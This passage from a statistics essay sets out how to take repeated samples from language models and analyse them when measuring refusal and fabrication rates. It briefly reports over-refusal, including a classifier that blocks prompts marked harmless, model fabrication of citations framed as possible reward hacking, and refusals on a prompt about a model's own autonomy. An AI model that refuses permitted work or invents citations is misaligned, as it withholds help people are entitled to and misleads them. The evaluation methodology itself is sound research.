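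Clustered standard errors correct for this. Let sᵢ be the average label on prompt i and s̄ the overall average. The usual formula sums (sᵢ − s̄)² over all prompts. The clustered version also adds the product (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) for every ordered pair of different prompts in the same family, then divides the total by n² and takes the square root. The standard error grows if prompts in the same family tend to fall on the same side of the average, because the products are then mostly positive, and stays about the same if their labels are unrelated, because the products cancel.

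Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic models. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in many languages, and tripled on DROP, which asks several questions about each passage.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of taking a fixed number of prompts from fewer sources. The prompts were grade-school math problems that a program generated by varying the details of templates. Each test had 100 problems, and a small Qwen model attempted each problem 16 times. The standard deviation of the score across tests was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Nominal 95% intervals computed without accounting for the templates covered the true score in 99% of the tests with 100 templates but in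 only 51% of the tests with ten.

A cluster bootstrap over templates raised coverage with ten templates to 85%. The method needs enough clusters to resample. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, its coverage was 53% with 40 tasks from two repositories and zero with one repository. Qiu got better coverage by widening the interval using correlations estimated beforehand from other data. If V variants share a source and their correlation is ρ, the interval needs to be √(1 + (V − 1)ρ) times as wide. For the mathematics problems ρ was 0.74, so the interval for ten variants needed to be 2.77 times as wide. With this correction, coverage returned to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated tests.

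Refusal tests can have the same problem. Wang and colleagues create their harmful prompts by combining 875 basic requests with 397 "skills", such as a roleplay frame. A model probably refuses two prompts at more similar rates if they share a request or a skill. Clustering by request alone would miss the overlap in skills. An evaluator adding prompts would do better to look for new requests than to generate more variants of old ones.

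### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Extra draws are worth much more in a comparison. If two models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract one model's rate from the other's on each prompt and average the differences. Prompts that both models always refuse, or never refuse, then contribute zero. The variance of the difference on a prompt is

variance for A + variance for B − 2 × covariance of A and B,

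so the more the models agree on which prompts to refuse, the smaller the error becomes.

Suppose model A behaves as in the 100-prompt example and model B differs only on the ten coin-flip prompts, which it refuses with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. B's behaviour rate is 18%, three points above A's. If the evaluator wants to generalise to other prompts, the standard error of the difference is:

| | 1 draw per prompt | 10 draws per prompt |
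|---|---|---|
| Each model gets its own 100 prompts | 5.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Both models get the same 100 prompts | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |

With separate prompts, the three-point difference is too small to distinguish from noise at any number of draws k. With shared prompts, it is 1.4 standard errors at one draw and 2.7 at ten. Pairing removes most of the between-prompt variance, and most of the remaining variance comes from the draws.

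Sida Wang made paired comparisons of more than a hundred thousand pairs of models across many correctness tests and found that the noise between draws usually exceeded the noise between questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half the standard error from the draws, so averaging many draws would more than halve the total error. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from the questions on SWE-bench Verified was about one sixth of that from the draws.

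Bay and Yearick's advice to add problems instead of samples is therefore a poor guide for a developer who wants to know whether a new version refuses more often than the old one on an existing test. This is consistent with the limit they describe, which concerns one model's average.

It is not yet known whether refusals follow the same pattern. Wang attributes the result to the similarity of current models, which do poorly on the same questions, and notes that all the data come from tests whose questions have correct answers. Two versions of one model probably refuse many of the same prompts. Models from two companies with different policies may have fewer refusals in common, and pairing would then help less.

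Miller gives a formula for planning such a comparison. To detect a true difference δ with 80% probability, in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the evaluator needs

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/k + σ_B²/k) / δ²

prompts, where ω² is the variance of the true per-prompt differences and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' mean within-prompt variances. For models A and B above, ω² is 0.0081 and the within-prompt variances are 0.025 and 0.016. Detecting the three-point difference takes 429 prompts with one draw each or 107 prompts with ten.

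In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one draw to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller uses an ω² of 1/9, but the correct value for evenly spread probabilities with a correlation of 0.5 between the models is 1/12. With that correction, the differences are 12.9 and 6.8 points, which makes the case for extra draws slightly stronger.

### Dividing a fixed budget

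If the evaluator pays only for responses and new prompts are free, one draw per prompt gives the smallest error for the wider population. For a fixed total of N = nk responses, the variance is (kσ_b² + σ_w²)/N, which rises with k. The same is true of a paired comparison. In the example above, 107 prompts with ten draws each use 1,070 responses per model, while the single-draw design uses 429.

New prompts are rarely free, though. Someone has to write and check them, and a fabrication test may also need a verified answer for each. If a prompt costs c_p and a response costs c_r, including the judge, then n prompts with k draws cost n(c_p + kc_r). Zhou and colleagues minimise the variance for a given total cost and obtain

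k = √(σ_w² c_p / (σ_b² c_r)).

In the 100-prompt example, about five draws per prompt are justified when a prompt costs 100 times as much as a response. The number doesn't have to be exact. On the LeetCode problems, five runs gave an interval only 9% wider than the optimum when problems cost a tenth of the price at which five was ideal, and 1.3% wider when they cost ten times that price.

The evaluator can also vary k from prompt to prompt. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes Neyman allocation, which gives each prompt draws in proportion to the standard deviation of its results, estimated from a few initial draws on every prompt. In the example, 90 of the 100 prompts always give the same result, so the ideal allocation gives almost all the draws to the ten coin-flip prompts. With 1,000 draws, this would reduce the fixed-set error from 0.5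 points to about 0.16, but the error for the wider population would barely change from 3.2 points.

Using a first stage of draws to decide how many more each prompt gets can understate the rate of an uncommon behaviour. If a prompt has a refusal probability of 0.1, there is a 59% chance that five first-stage draws include no refusals. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the prompt gets no further draws and its recorded rate stays at 0%. If the other 41% of such prompts get many more draws and come out near 10%, the average over all of them is about 4%, less than half the true rate. An evaluator can avoid this by using the first stage only to set the allocation, giving every prompt some draws in the second stage, and computing the rate from those alone.

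*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) also divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, its method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, each with 1,100 outputs. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

### How many draws evaluators take

There is no standard number. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced a draft guide in early 2026, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". Published work ranges widely:

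| Evaluation | Draws per prompt |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, refusal, over-refusal and other behaviours | 40 |
| *Not the Same Protector*, one scenario under several conditions | 30 |
| Larsen, refusal of harmful requests | 5 at each of 4 temperatures |
| Zhou and colleagues, programming | 5 under each of 2 prompt templates |
| Public submissions to SWE-bench Verified that Qiu analysed | 1 |

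Some of the spread reflects different aims. Wang and colleagues need a difficulty rating for every prompt, and chose 40 draws so they could tell chance variation on a prompt from a poor fit of their statistical model. Someone who wants only the average over many prompts doesn't need a rating for each one.

Some evaluation software lets the user choose the number of draws. LatticeFlow's *Per-sample Trials* describes a framework in which a test's author sets the number of trials and whoever runs the test can override it. The manual's example uses five trials and reports whether at least one was correct. The framework averages any other numeric score unless the author chooses another rule, so the same five responses can give an any-of-5 rate for one score and a behaviour rate for another.

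One attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task is enough to estimate a system's average score. Qiu had 129 single-attempt submissions, but none of them on its own shows how much the score would change if the same system attempted the same 500 tasks again.

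## How to tell the usual response from an occasional one

Suppose a model refuses a request on four draws out of five and answers it on the fifth. The answer might be a rare exception, or the model might answer almost half the time. Someone who only wants the average over many prompts doesn't need to know which, because the errors on single prompts tend to cancel. But an evaluator does need to know before recording a particular prompt as "refused" or dismissing a harmful reply as a one-off.

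### A test for the modal response

An evaluator can test whether refusal is the most common response to a prompt. With only two labels, refusal is the most common if its probability is above one half. The evaluator assumes that the model refuses at most half the time, then calculates how likely a set of draws as one-sided as the observed one would be.

If a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time, the chance that every draw is a refusal is 6.25% with four draws and 3.1% with five. An evaluator therefore needs at least five draws, all refusals, to reject at the 5% level the hypothesis that the model refuses at most half the time. If some draws aren't refusals, the evaluator needs a larger sample, such as 7 refusals out of 8, 9 out of 10, 15 out of 20 or 26 out of 40.

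This test is one-sided, so the evaluator must choose refusal as the candidate before looking at the draws. If they wait to see which label is more common, either label could mislead them by chance. For a prompt that the model refuses half the time, five draws will all have the same label 6.25% of the time, so the minimum rises to six draws.

If a model refuses in all five draws, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its refusal probability is 55%, just as the upper bound is 45% after five draws without a refusal. Five refusals are therefore enough to show that refusal is the usual response, but not that the model always refuses. Showing that exceptions are rare takes many more draws. For example, it takes 29 refusals in a row to show that the model refuses more than 90% of the time.

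With three labels, the most common response may have a probability below one half, so the evaluator can compare the two leading labels and ignore the rest. One request in Larsen's data drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers. If refusals and partial answers were equally likely, the 17 draws that gave one or the other would include at least 10 refusals 31% of the time, so these 20 draws don't establish which response the model usually gives.

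### How many draws a majority vote needs

A simpler procedure is to take an odd number of draws and record the label that most of them get. If the modal response has a probability of 0.9, three draws give the right majority when all three agree (0.9³) or when exactly two do (3 × 0.9² × 0.1), which adds up to 97.2%. For probabilities nearer one half, a good approximation to the number of draws that makes the vote right 95% of the time is

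k ≈ 2.71 × p(1 − p) / (p − ½)².

The squared term in the denominator means that halving the distance from one half requires about four times as many draws.

| Probability of the modal response | Draws for a majority vote to be right 95% of the time | Lowest possible average for a sequential test with 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 36 |
| 0.6 | 65 | 149 |
| 0.55 | about 270 | about 600 |
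| 0.51 | about 6,800 | about 15,000 |
| 0.5 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The middle column is useful only if the evaluator already knows roughly how strong the majority is. An evaluator who sees two refusals and one answer can't tell whether the refusal probability is 0.9 or 0.55, and the vote is much less reliable at 0.55. A 95% chance of passing the test in the previous section takes roughly four times as many draws as getting the majority vote right, with 13 needed at a probability of 0.9 and about 265 at 0.6.

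### Stopping when the majority is clear

The number of draws an evaluator needs depends on the probability they are trying to learn, so it is hard to choose in advance. With sequential sampling, the evaluator keeps drawing until the evidence is strong enough. Clear prompts then need few draws, and most of the draws go to prompts where the result is close.

Repeating the ordinary test after every draw doesn't work, because each test is another chance of a false result. Suppose a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time. An evaluator who tests after each of 20 draws, and stops at the first p-value below 5%, will wrongly declare refusal the majority response 9.9% of the time. If they would declare either label the majority, they will wrongly declare one about 20% of the time. With unlimited draws, a false declaration becomes almost certain.

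Statisticians have designed "anytime-valid" tests, whose error rate holds however often the evaluator looks. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences*, build a rule for finding the mode out of a test for two categories. If x of n draws were refusals, the two-category test, with all rates equally plausible at the start, computes

2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × C(n, x)].

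After each draw, the evaluator can divide the probability of the observed sequence, averaged over all possible refusal rates, by its probability at a refusal rate of one half. If the model refuses a prompt half the time, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop sampling when it does. The ratio reaches 20 after eight identical draws, or at a split of 11 to 1 or 14 to 2. When all draws agree, being able to check after every draw therefore requires two more draws than the six that a fixed two-sided test needs.

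The number of draws needed depends on the stopping rule. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) offers a rule based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. With two labels and a 5% error rate, that rule needs 21 identical draws to reach the conclusion that Jain and colleagues' method reaches after eight.

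Much of the recent work on stopping rules is meant for self-consistency, a technique in which software asks a model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. A good stopping rule lowers the computing costs. The same mathematics applies to refusal labels. *CITE* (2026) gives a rule that suits three labels. The evaluator chooses a target label in advance and keeps a running score, which rises by a fixed percentage when the target appears and falls by the same percentage when its closest rival appears. Any other label leaves the score unchanged.

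Every valid rule becomes slow near one half. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a test for an absolute majority and shows that its cost depends on the quantity

d = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p)),

which measures how different a probability of p is from an even split. A test that allows a 5% error rate, and is sure to stop eventually whenever there is a majority, needs at least ln(20)/d draws on average. This gives the last column of the table. Close to one half, d is about 2(p − ½)², so it shrinks quickly, and at exactly one half it is zero. Neither label is then modal. There is no right answer for extra draws to reveal, and a valid test will run forever at least 95% of the time.

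An evaluator therefore needs a limit on draws and a third verdict for prompts without a clear majority. *BARS* (2026) includes both, with a fixed budget of draws and the option of declining to name a majority. It also describes an alternative rule that stops when the last few answers are all the same. With a window of five, that rule would stop after an average of 31 draws on a prompt with two equally likely answers, and would wrongly report one of them as the majority.

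A result of "no clear majority" is still informative. If 20 of 40 draws are refusals, the Wilson interval for the refusal rate runs from 35% to 65%. This may be the most important fact about the prompt for a user, and labeling the result "refused" or "answered" would hide it.

### Larsen's measurements

Larsen measured how often refusal labels change and how well a few draws predict the majority label. The figures here come from the study's October 2026 revision and use the 20 labeled responses per prompt described earlier, five at each of four temperatures.

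Larsen counts a "flip" if a prompt's responses got more than one label. A prompt is "unstable" if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share the most common label.

| Model | Prompts that flip, all 20 configurations | Unstable prompts | Prompts that flip, temperature 0 | Prompts that flip, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.3% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
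| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.8% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

The 18–28% in the first column overstates the share of prompts on which the model has no settled response, because a single differing label counts as a flip. The flip rate therefore behaves like an any-of-k rate and rises with the number of draws. A prompt that a model refuses 95% of the time will flip in 23% of sets of five draws and in 64% of sets of twenty. In each of the four models, more than half of the prompts that flipped still had at least 16 labels in agreement, so these prompts mostly have a usual response with occasional departures from it.

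On more than half of the prompts that flipped, the model only moved between refusing and giving limited help with warnings. Averaged over the models, 24.9% of prompts flipped when Larsen used three labels. The figure fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted them as refusals. Some of the remaining flips come from the judge, which a later section covers.

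An occasional response can still matter, because a user can repeat the prompt until it appears. Larsen found 454 combinations of prompt and model with at least one fully compliant response, and for the median combination, a user would expect to need only two attempts to get one. That estimate is probably too low. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time and happens to do so once in 20 draws, the estimate is 20 attempts when the true average is 100. The calculation also leaves out prompts with the same 1% rate but no compliant draw.

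To find out how many draws an evaluator needs, Larsen repeatedly picked a few of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to each prompt and compared their majority label with that of the full set. The full set contained all 20 responses for the pooled column and five for each single temperature.

| Draws | All temperatures pooled | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
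| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 100% (full set) | 100% (full set) | 100% (full set) | 100% (full set) |
| 10 | 97.8% | | | | |
| 20 | 100% (full set) | | | | |

Larsen recommends at least three draws per prompt, and ten or more before deciding whether to deploy a model. In a December 2025 version of the paper, Larsen put the reliability of three draws at more than 97%. The revision lowers this figure to 95% but keeps the recommendation of three.

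### Whether three draws are enough

The agreement figures overstate how well a few draws identify the usual response, because the reference label comes from the same draws. If a model is equally likely to give either of two responses to a prompt, neither is usual, and a single draw should match an independent reference label half the time. But a single draw matches the majority of a set of five that includes it 69% of the time on average. The majority of three draws from that set matches the majority of all five 81% of the time, and using all five gives 100% agreement because the two labels are the same. A fairer check would compare a few draws with the majority of a separate and much larger set.

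Easy prompts also dominate the averages. With the judge used in this test, Llama got the same label on all 20 responses for 68% of prompts, so a single draw on those prompts can't differ from the reference. All of the disagreement comes from the other 32%, where a single draw differs from the majority about 23% of the time and three draws about 15% of the time. An evaluator who takes repeated draws to sort out the doubtful prompts should expect error rates closer to these than to the headline 5%. The true rates are probably higher, because the draws also count toward the reference label.

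Under a binomial model, the majority of three draws matches the usual response 95% of the time only if that response has a probability of at least about 0.87. At 0.7 the majority is right 78% of the time, and at 0.6 only 65%. A two-to-one vote is especially weak evidence. If the refusal probability is either q or 1 − q, the strength of the evidence depends only on the lead, so a two-to-one vote is no better than a single draw for telling which it is. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) proves a related result for stopping rules. If a rule doesn't stop after one draw, and doesn't accept a lead at higher counts that it would reject at lower ones, it can't stop until the leading answer is at least two ahead. An evaluator can reasonably accept three unanimous draws for a rough screen, but should keep sampling after a split.

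Pooling the temperatures causes a different problem, because the pooled majority describes a mixture of settings that no user would encounter. Suppose a model always refuses a prompt at temperature 1.0 and always complies at the other three. Its response is predictable at each setting, but the pooled data contain 15 compliant responses and 5 refusals, so the prompt counts as unstable under Larsen's definition. The columns for single temperatures avoid this problem, but they have only five responses per prompt, which is just enough to reject the hypothesis that a response occurs at most half the time when all five agree.

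The recommendation of three draws applies to labelling single prompts. One draw per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the behaviour rate even where labels are unstable, whereas majority votes can distort it. If a model complies with every prompt 20% of the time, a majority vote over three draws will label only 10.4% of prompts as compliance, and a vote over fifteen draws only about 0.4%. Larsen recommends majority voting for high-stakes decisions, but an evaluator who reports only the majority label will miss the occasional harmful responses that make such decisions difficult.

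*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports four to eight repeated runs per model with greedy decoding. Between 12% and 58% of the texts were identical from one run to another, and the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. Changes to and from refusal nearly offset each other, but the paper's main summary score, the harm gap, still moved by 0.01 to 0.06 between runs. A difference of a few hundredths between two models on that score could therefore be noise.

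Three draws per prompt are a sensible minimum for finding prompts that need a closer look, but too few to establish which response is usual for those prompts.

### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Broadwater takes many more draws on fewer prompts. The method, Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing, is adapted from electronics, where engineers expose components to heat or vibration so that faults appear sooner. Broadwater stresses the model by repeating prompts and raising the sampling temperature. He first tried this on one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, which failed on about 5.5% of responses at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1.0.

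The main experiment used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the public benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Broadwater ran each prompt three times at temperature 0 to imitate an ordinary benchmark. For the deeper test, Broadwater ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

With three draws, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma scored 0.978 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 100 draws, the failure rates were 7.8% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.5% for Gemma. Broadwater concludes that testing with few draws can hide large differences in reliability.

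The comparison doesn't support this conclusion as it stands, because three draws and 100 draws estimate the same average. Part of the gap comes from scoring. The shallow score gives half credit to a response that neither clearly refuses a harmful request nor provides harmful content, while the deep test counts it as a full failure. Scoring Broadwater's 100-draw labels with half credit gives Gemma 0.876 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.924, still well below their shallow scores. The shallow test had 270 responses per model, so with independent draws chance would rarely move either score by more than about five points, but Gemma's remaining gap is ten points. Something besides depth must differ between the two tests, perhaps the way the judge applied the rubric.

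The definition of failure greatly affects how models compare. The judge, GPT-4o mini, put each response into one category, and everything except "safe and coherent" counted as a failure, including incoherent text.

| Share of responses at temperature 0 | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| No explicit refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Incoherent | 6.1% | 0% |
| All failures | 7.8% | 19.5% |

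Incoherent text makes up more than three quarters of GPT-OSS-20B's failures. If only harmful responses count, Gemma fails 4.25 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. Adding responses without an explicit refusal raises the ratio to 11.4, and adding incoherent text lowers it to 2.5. Broadwater reports all three ratios, so readers can choose the one that fits their purpose. A measurement of refusal needs a separate category for incoherent text, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. The judge's instructions also count some cut-off sentences as incoherent, so a token cap could raise a model's failure rate just because its responses are long.

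The averages don't separate usual failures from occasional ones. A failure rate of 19.5% could mean that Gemma fails every time on about a fifth of the prompts, or about a fifth of the time on all of them. Broadwater reports that the share of prompts with no failures is lower in the deep test for every model, but that share should fall as the number of draws grows, just as an any-of-k rate rises. With 100 draws on each prompt, a histogram of the 90 failure rates would show how many prompts a model usually fails on and how many it fails on only occasionally.

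### Why Dynamic Boundary Evaluation takes 40 draws

Wang and colleagues look for prompts with a pass probability near 0.5, where a majority vote works worst. They argue that these prompts are the most useful for placing models on a common scale of ability, which is the goal of their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation.

They use the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each prompt a difficulty β. The probability that the model passes the prompt is

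p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β))).

When a model's ability equals a prompt's difficulty, the model passes half the time, and a small increase in ability noticeably changes the pass rate. An improvement that raises the pass rate from 50% to 60% on such a prompt would raise it only from 99% to 99.3% on a very easy one, and detecting the second change would take a very large number of draws. Each draw contributes information p(1 − p) about the model's ability, where p is the probability of passing. This is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so one draw on a prompt that the model passes half the time gives about as much information as 25 draws on a prompt that it passes 99% of the time.

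One reason for using 40 draws for each pairing of model and prompt is precision. At a pass probability of 0.5, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points, which is small enough to tell a boundary prompt from one that the model nearly always passes. Forty draws would not settle which response is most common on a boundary prompt. If the pass probability is 0.6, only about 32% of sets of 40 draws contain the 26 or more passes needed to reject the hypothesis that the model passes at most half the time. This doesn't affect the method, which uses the pass rate directly and never converts it to a label.

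The other justification concerns errors in the Rasch model itself. Suppose the formula predicts a pass rate of 50% on a prompt and the true rate differs by 30 points. With a single draw per prompt, the usual measure of misfit, a squared and standardised residual, averages 1.36. A perfect fit gives 1 and the conventional acceptable range is 0.5 to 1.5, so the error goes unnoticed. With N draws the expected value is about

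1 + N × δ² / (p(1 − p)),

where δ is the size of the error. At N = 40 this is about 15, far outside the acceptable range. One draw can't show whether a surprising result came from chance or from a bad prediction, but 40 draws usually can.

Wang and colleagues started with 500 candidate prompts in each of four categories and tested them on nine open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Drawing 40 responses to each prompt from each model would take 180,000 responses per category, so they sampled in two stages. Each model first gave 14 responses to a prompt. They dropped the prompt if each of the nine models either passed all 14 times or failed all 14 times, and otherwise took the remaining 26 draws. They chose 14 because it is the smallest number of draws for which a model with a 20% pass rate, the edge of the range they wanted to keep, has less than a 5% chance of failing every time (4.4%).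 Sampling in two stages reduced the number of responses by 15% on average, ranging from 3.5% for the category that tests whether models give in to user pressure to 33.5% for the one that tests instruction following.

Wang and colleagues also built a search that creates new boundary prompts for a given model. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the predicted pass probability averaged between 0.47 and 0.63 for seven of the nine models. For the other two it was 0.71 and 0.83, so either the search missed the boundary or the Rasch formula fitted those models poorly. A score from this method describes behaviour on prompts chosen to be borderline, so measuring how often a model refuses ordinary requests requires different prompts.

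### Repeated draws on frontier models

The models in these studies are mostly small or old. Larsen points out that larger or closed models may be either more or less stable. The evidence on recent commercial models comes from fewer draws or fewer prompts.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) covers six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It screened 7,664 prompts with one draw per model, then took four new draws in a second pass. A prompt counts as "movable" if those four draws include at least one refusal and one non-refusal. Four draws will identify 88% of prompts that a model refuses half the time, but only about 34% of prompts that it refuses nine times in ten. The label is therefore better at finding prompts with no usual response than prompts with a usual response and occasional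 exceptions.

The same screening shows that a refusal may not come from the model. An input classifier, a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, blocked 794 of the prompts sent to Opus 5, while the model itself wrote 790 refusals. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from collections whose makers had labeled the prompts harmless. Either the classifier or the model can be consistent or erratic on a given prompt, so an evaluator should record their refusals separately before deciding which response is usual.

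*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly gave models the same prompt, which asked them to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its web interface. Through the programming interface, the same version gave a score of 25 every time. Fifteen refusals out of 15 leave no real doubt that refusal was the usual response on the web, but they don't show how the same model would respond under a different system prompt and settings.

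GPT-5.1 Chat refused that prompt in 6 of 20 runs on one date and 3 of 20 on another, even at a temperature of zero. The 14 answers on the first date are narrowly too few to establish that answering was the usual response, because a model equally likely to answer or refuse would answer at least 14 times out of 20 with a probability of 5.8%. The 17 answers on the second date are enough. The difference between 6 and 3 refusals could easily arise by chance, so it doesn't show that the model had become more willing to answer. The paper's average scores for this model leave out the refusals, so they describe only the runs in which it answered, not its overall response to the prompt.

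Small changes in wording can affect the result more than variation between draws. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. On one task, about the model's own autonomy, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain outcome came first. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused. An evaluator who used only one order could take hundreds of draws, identify the usual response with great confidence, and reach the opposite conclusion from an evaluator who used the other order.

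## What repeated draws show about fabrication

For a refusal, an evaluator usually needs only the label, but a fabrication also has content, which can vary between draws. Suppose someone asks a model ten times who wrote a paper that doesn't exist. The fabrication rate is 100% whether the model names the same author every time or ten different ones, but a user who asks twice will notice a contradiction only if the names differ.

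Each draw either contains a fabrication or doesn't, so the intervals and majority tests for refusals apply unchanged. The evaluator needs prompts on which any answer is an invention, and checking that a made-up paper doesn't happen to exist takes some work. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) wrote 300 questions with no correct citation. Naboulsi searched four databases of papers and court cases for each candidate and dropped any with a near-match in the title, then any that a language model placed too close in meaning to one of the top search results. In a trial, the check on meaning caught all 30 known near-duplicates. It also rejected three of six pairs of papers that were related but different, so it tends to discard usable questions rather than admit bad ones.

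### Comparing the content of draws

For names, package names and identifiers, the evaluator can compare the text directly after removing differences in capitals, punctuation and initials.

Sentences need to be grouped by meaning. The usual rule puts two responses in the same group if each implies the other, and a smaller language model checks each pair. "Anna Berg wrote it" and "Its author is Anna Berg" belong together. "Anna Berg wrote it in 2014" implies both of them, but neither implies the date, so a strict rule puts it in a separate group. An evaluator who cares only about the author should extract the name from each response and compare the names.

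The last step is to measure how widely the draws spread over the groups. If nᵢ of the n draws fall in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ (nᵢ/n) ln(nᵢ/n).

The entropy of the grouped draws is zero when all n draws fall in one group and reaches its maximum, ln n, when every draw is in its own group. If six of ten draws name one author, three name another and one names a third, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90.

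| Ten draws about a non-existent paper | Fabrication rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different authors | 100% | 2.30 |
| Three authors, named 6, 3 and 1 times | 100% | 0.90 |
| The same author ten times | 100% | 0 |
| Five different authors, five replies that no such paper exists | 50% | 1.50 |
| Ten replies that no such paper exists | 0% | 0 |

Entropy can't replace the fabrication rate, because ten identical inventions and ten correct denials both score zero.

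### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

Researchers first used this kind of comparison to detect fabrications without looking anything up. A model's draws should agree when it has learned a fact and differ when it is guessing.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) samples several responses to a prompt and checks whether they are consistent with each sentence of the response under test. It needs only the text of the responses, so it works on commercial models that return only text. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), it scored above 93% on a measure combining precision and recall when finding false sentences in biographies written by GPT-3.

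*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, 2023) applied the idea to books and articles. After a model cited a work, Agrawal asked it further questions about that work, such as who wrote it. Models including GPT-4 often gave inconsistent author lists for invented works and accurate lists for real ones.

Semantic entropy, the entropy over the groups of meaning described above, was introduced by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023 and developed by Farquhar and colleagues in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. One version weights each group by the probabilities the model gave to its texts, and a simpler version counts draws. Farquhar and colleagues computed the entropy from ten draws at a temperature of 1.0, then used it to judge a separate answer generated at 0.1. The score therefore describes how uncertain the model is about the question and would be the same for any answer to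 it.

Long responses contain many claims, so a single entropy for the whole text isn't very useful. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) scores each claim separately. A classifier decides whether each of 25 other draws supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and the score is the entropy over those three groups. If a model invents a detail once and none of the 25 draws mentions it, all 25 fall in the "neither" group and the entropy is zero, the same as for a claim that all 25 support.

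### How many draws the measures need

An entropy estimated from ten draws can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30. If a model picks evenly among a hundred invented authors, the true entropy is 4.61, and ten draws will give at most half of that. Estimates from different numbers of draws are therefore comparable only if the true entropy is low.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the shortfall in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They took an estimate from 100 draws as the true value and found that the simple count-based entropy from ten draws was too low on average. It is too low because some groups haven't appeared yet. If the second most common group is half as likely as the most common, the third a third as likely, and so on, ten draws miss an average of at least one group when there are five or more.

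Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. One of their formulas uses the number of groups seen exactly once, f₁. If k groups appear in n draws, the estimated total is

kn / (n − f₁).

For the authors named six, three and one times, this gives 3 × 10 / 9, or 3.3. For ten different authors, the formula divides by zero, so it fails when the invented content is least stable. In that case, McCabe and colleagues use an estimate based on how strongly the responses imply one another. They then use the estimated number of groups to correct the entropy. The corrected version had a lower average squared error than the simple one for all five models on all four question sets. On biomedical questions, which can have up to 15 reference answers, it cut the error by more than half.

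Detection needs fewer draws than this suggests, because a detector only has to rank doubtful answers above sound ones. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from each of four question sets, with three open models, and tested how well the entropy of a few draws picks out wrong answers. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages over the twelve combinations of model and question set are:

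| Method | 2 draws | 5 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.75 | 0.78 |

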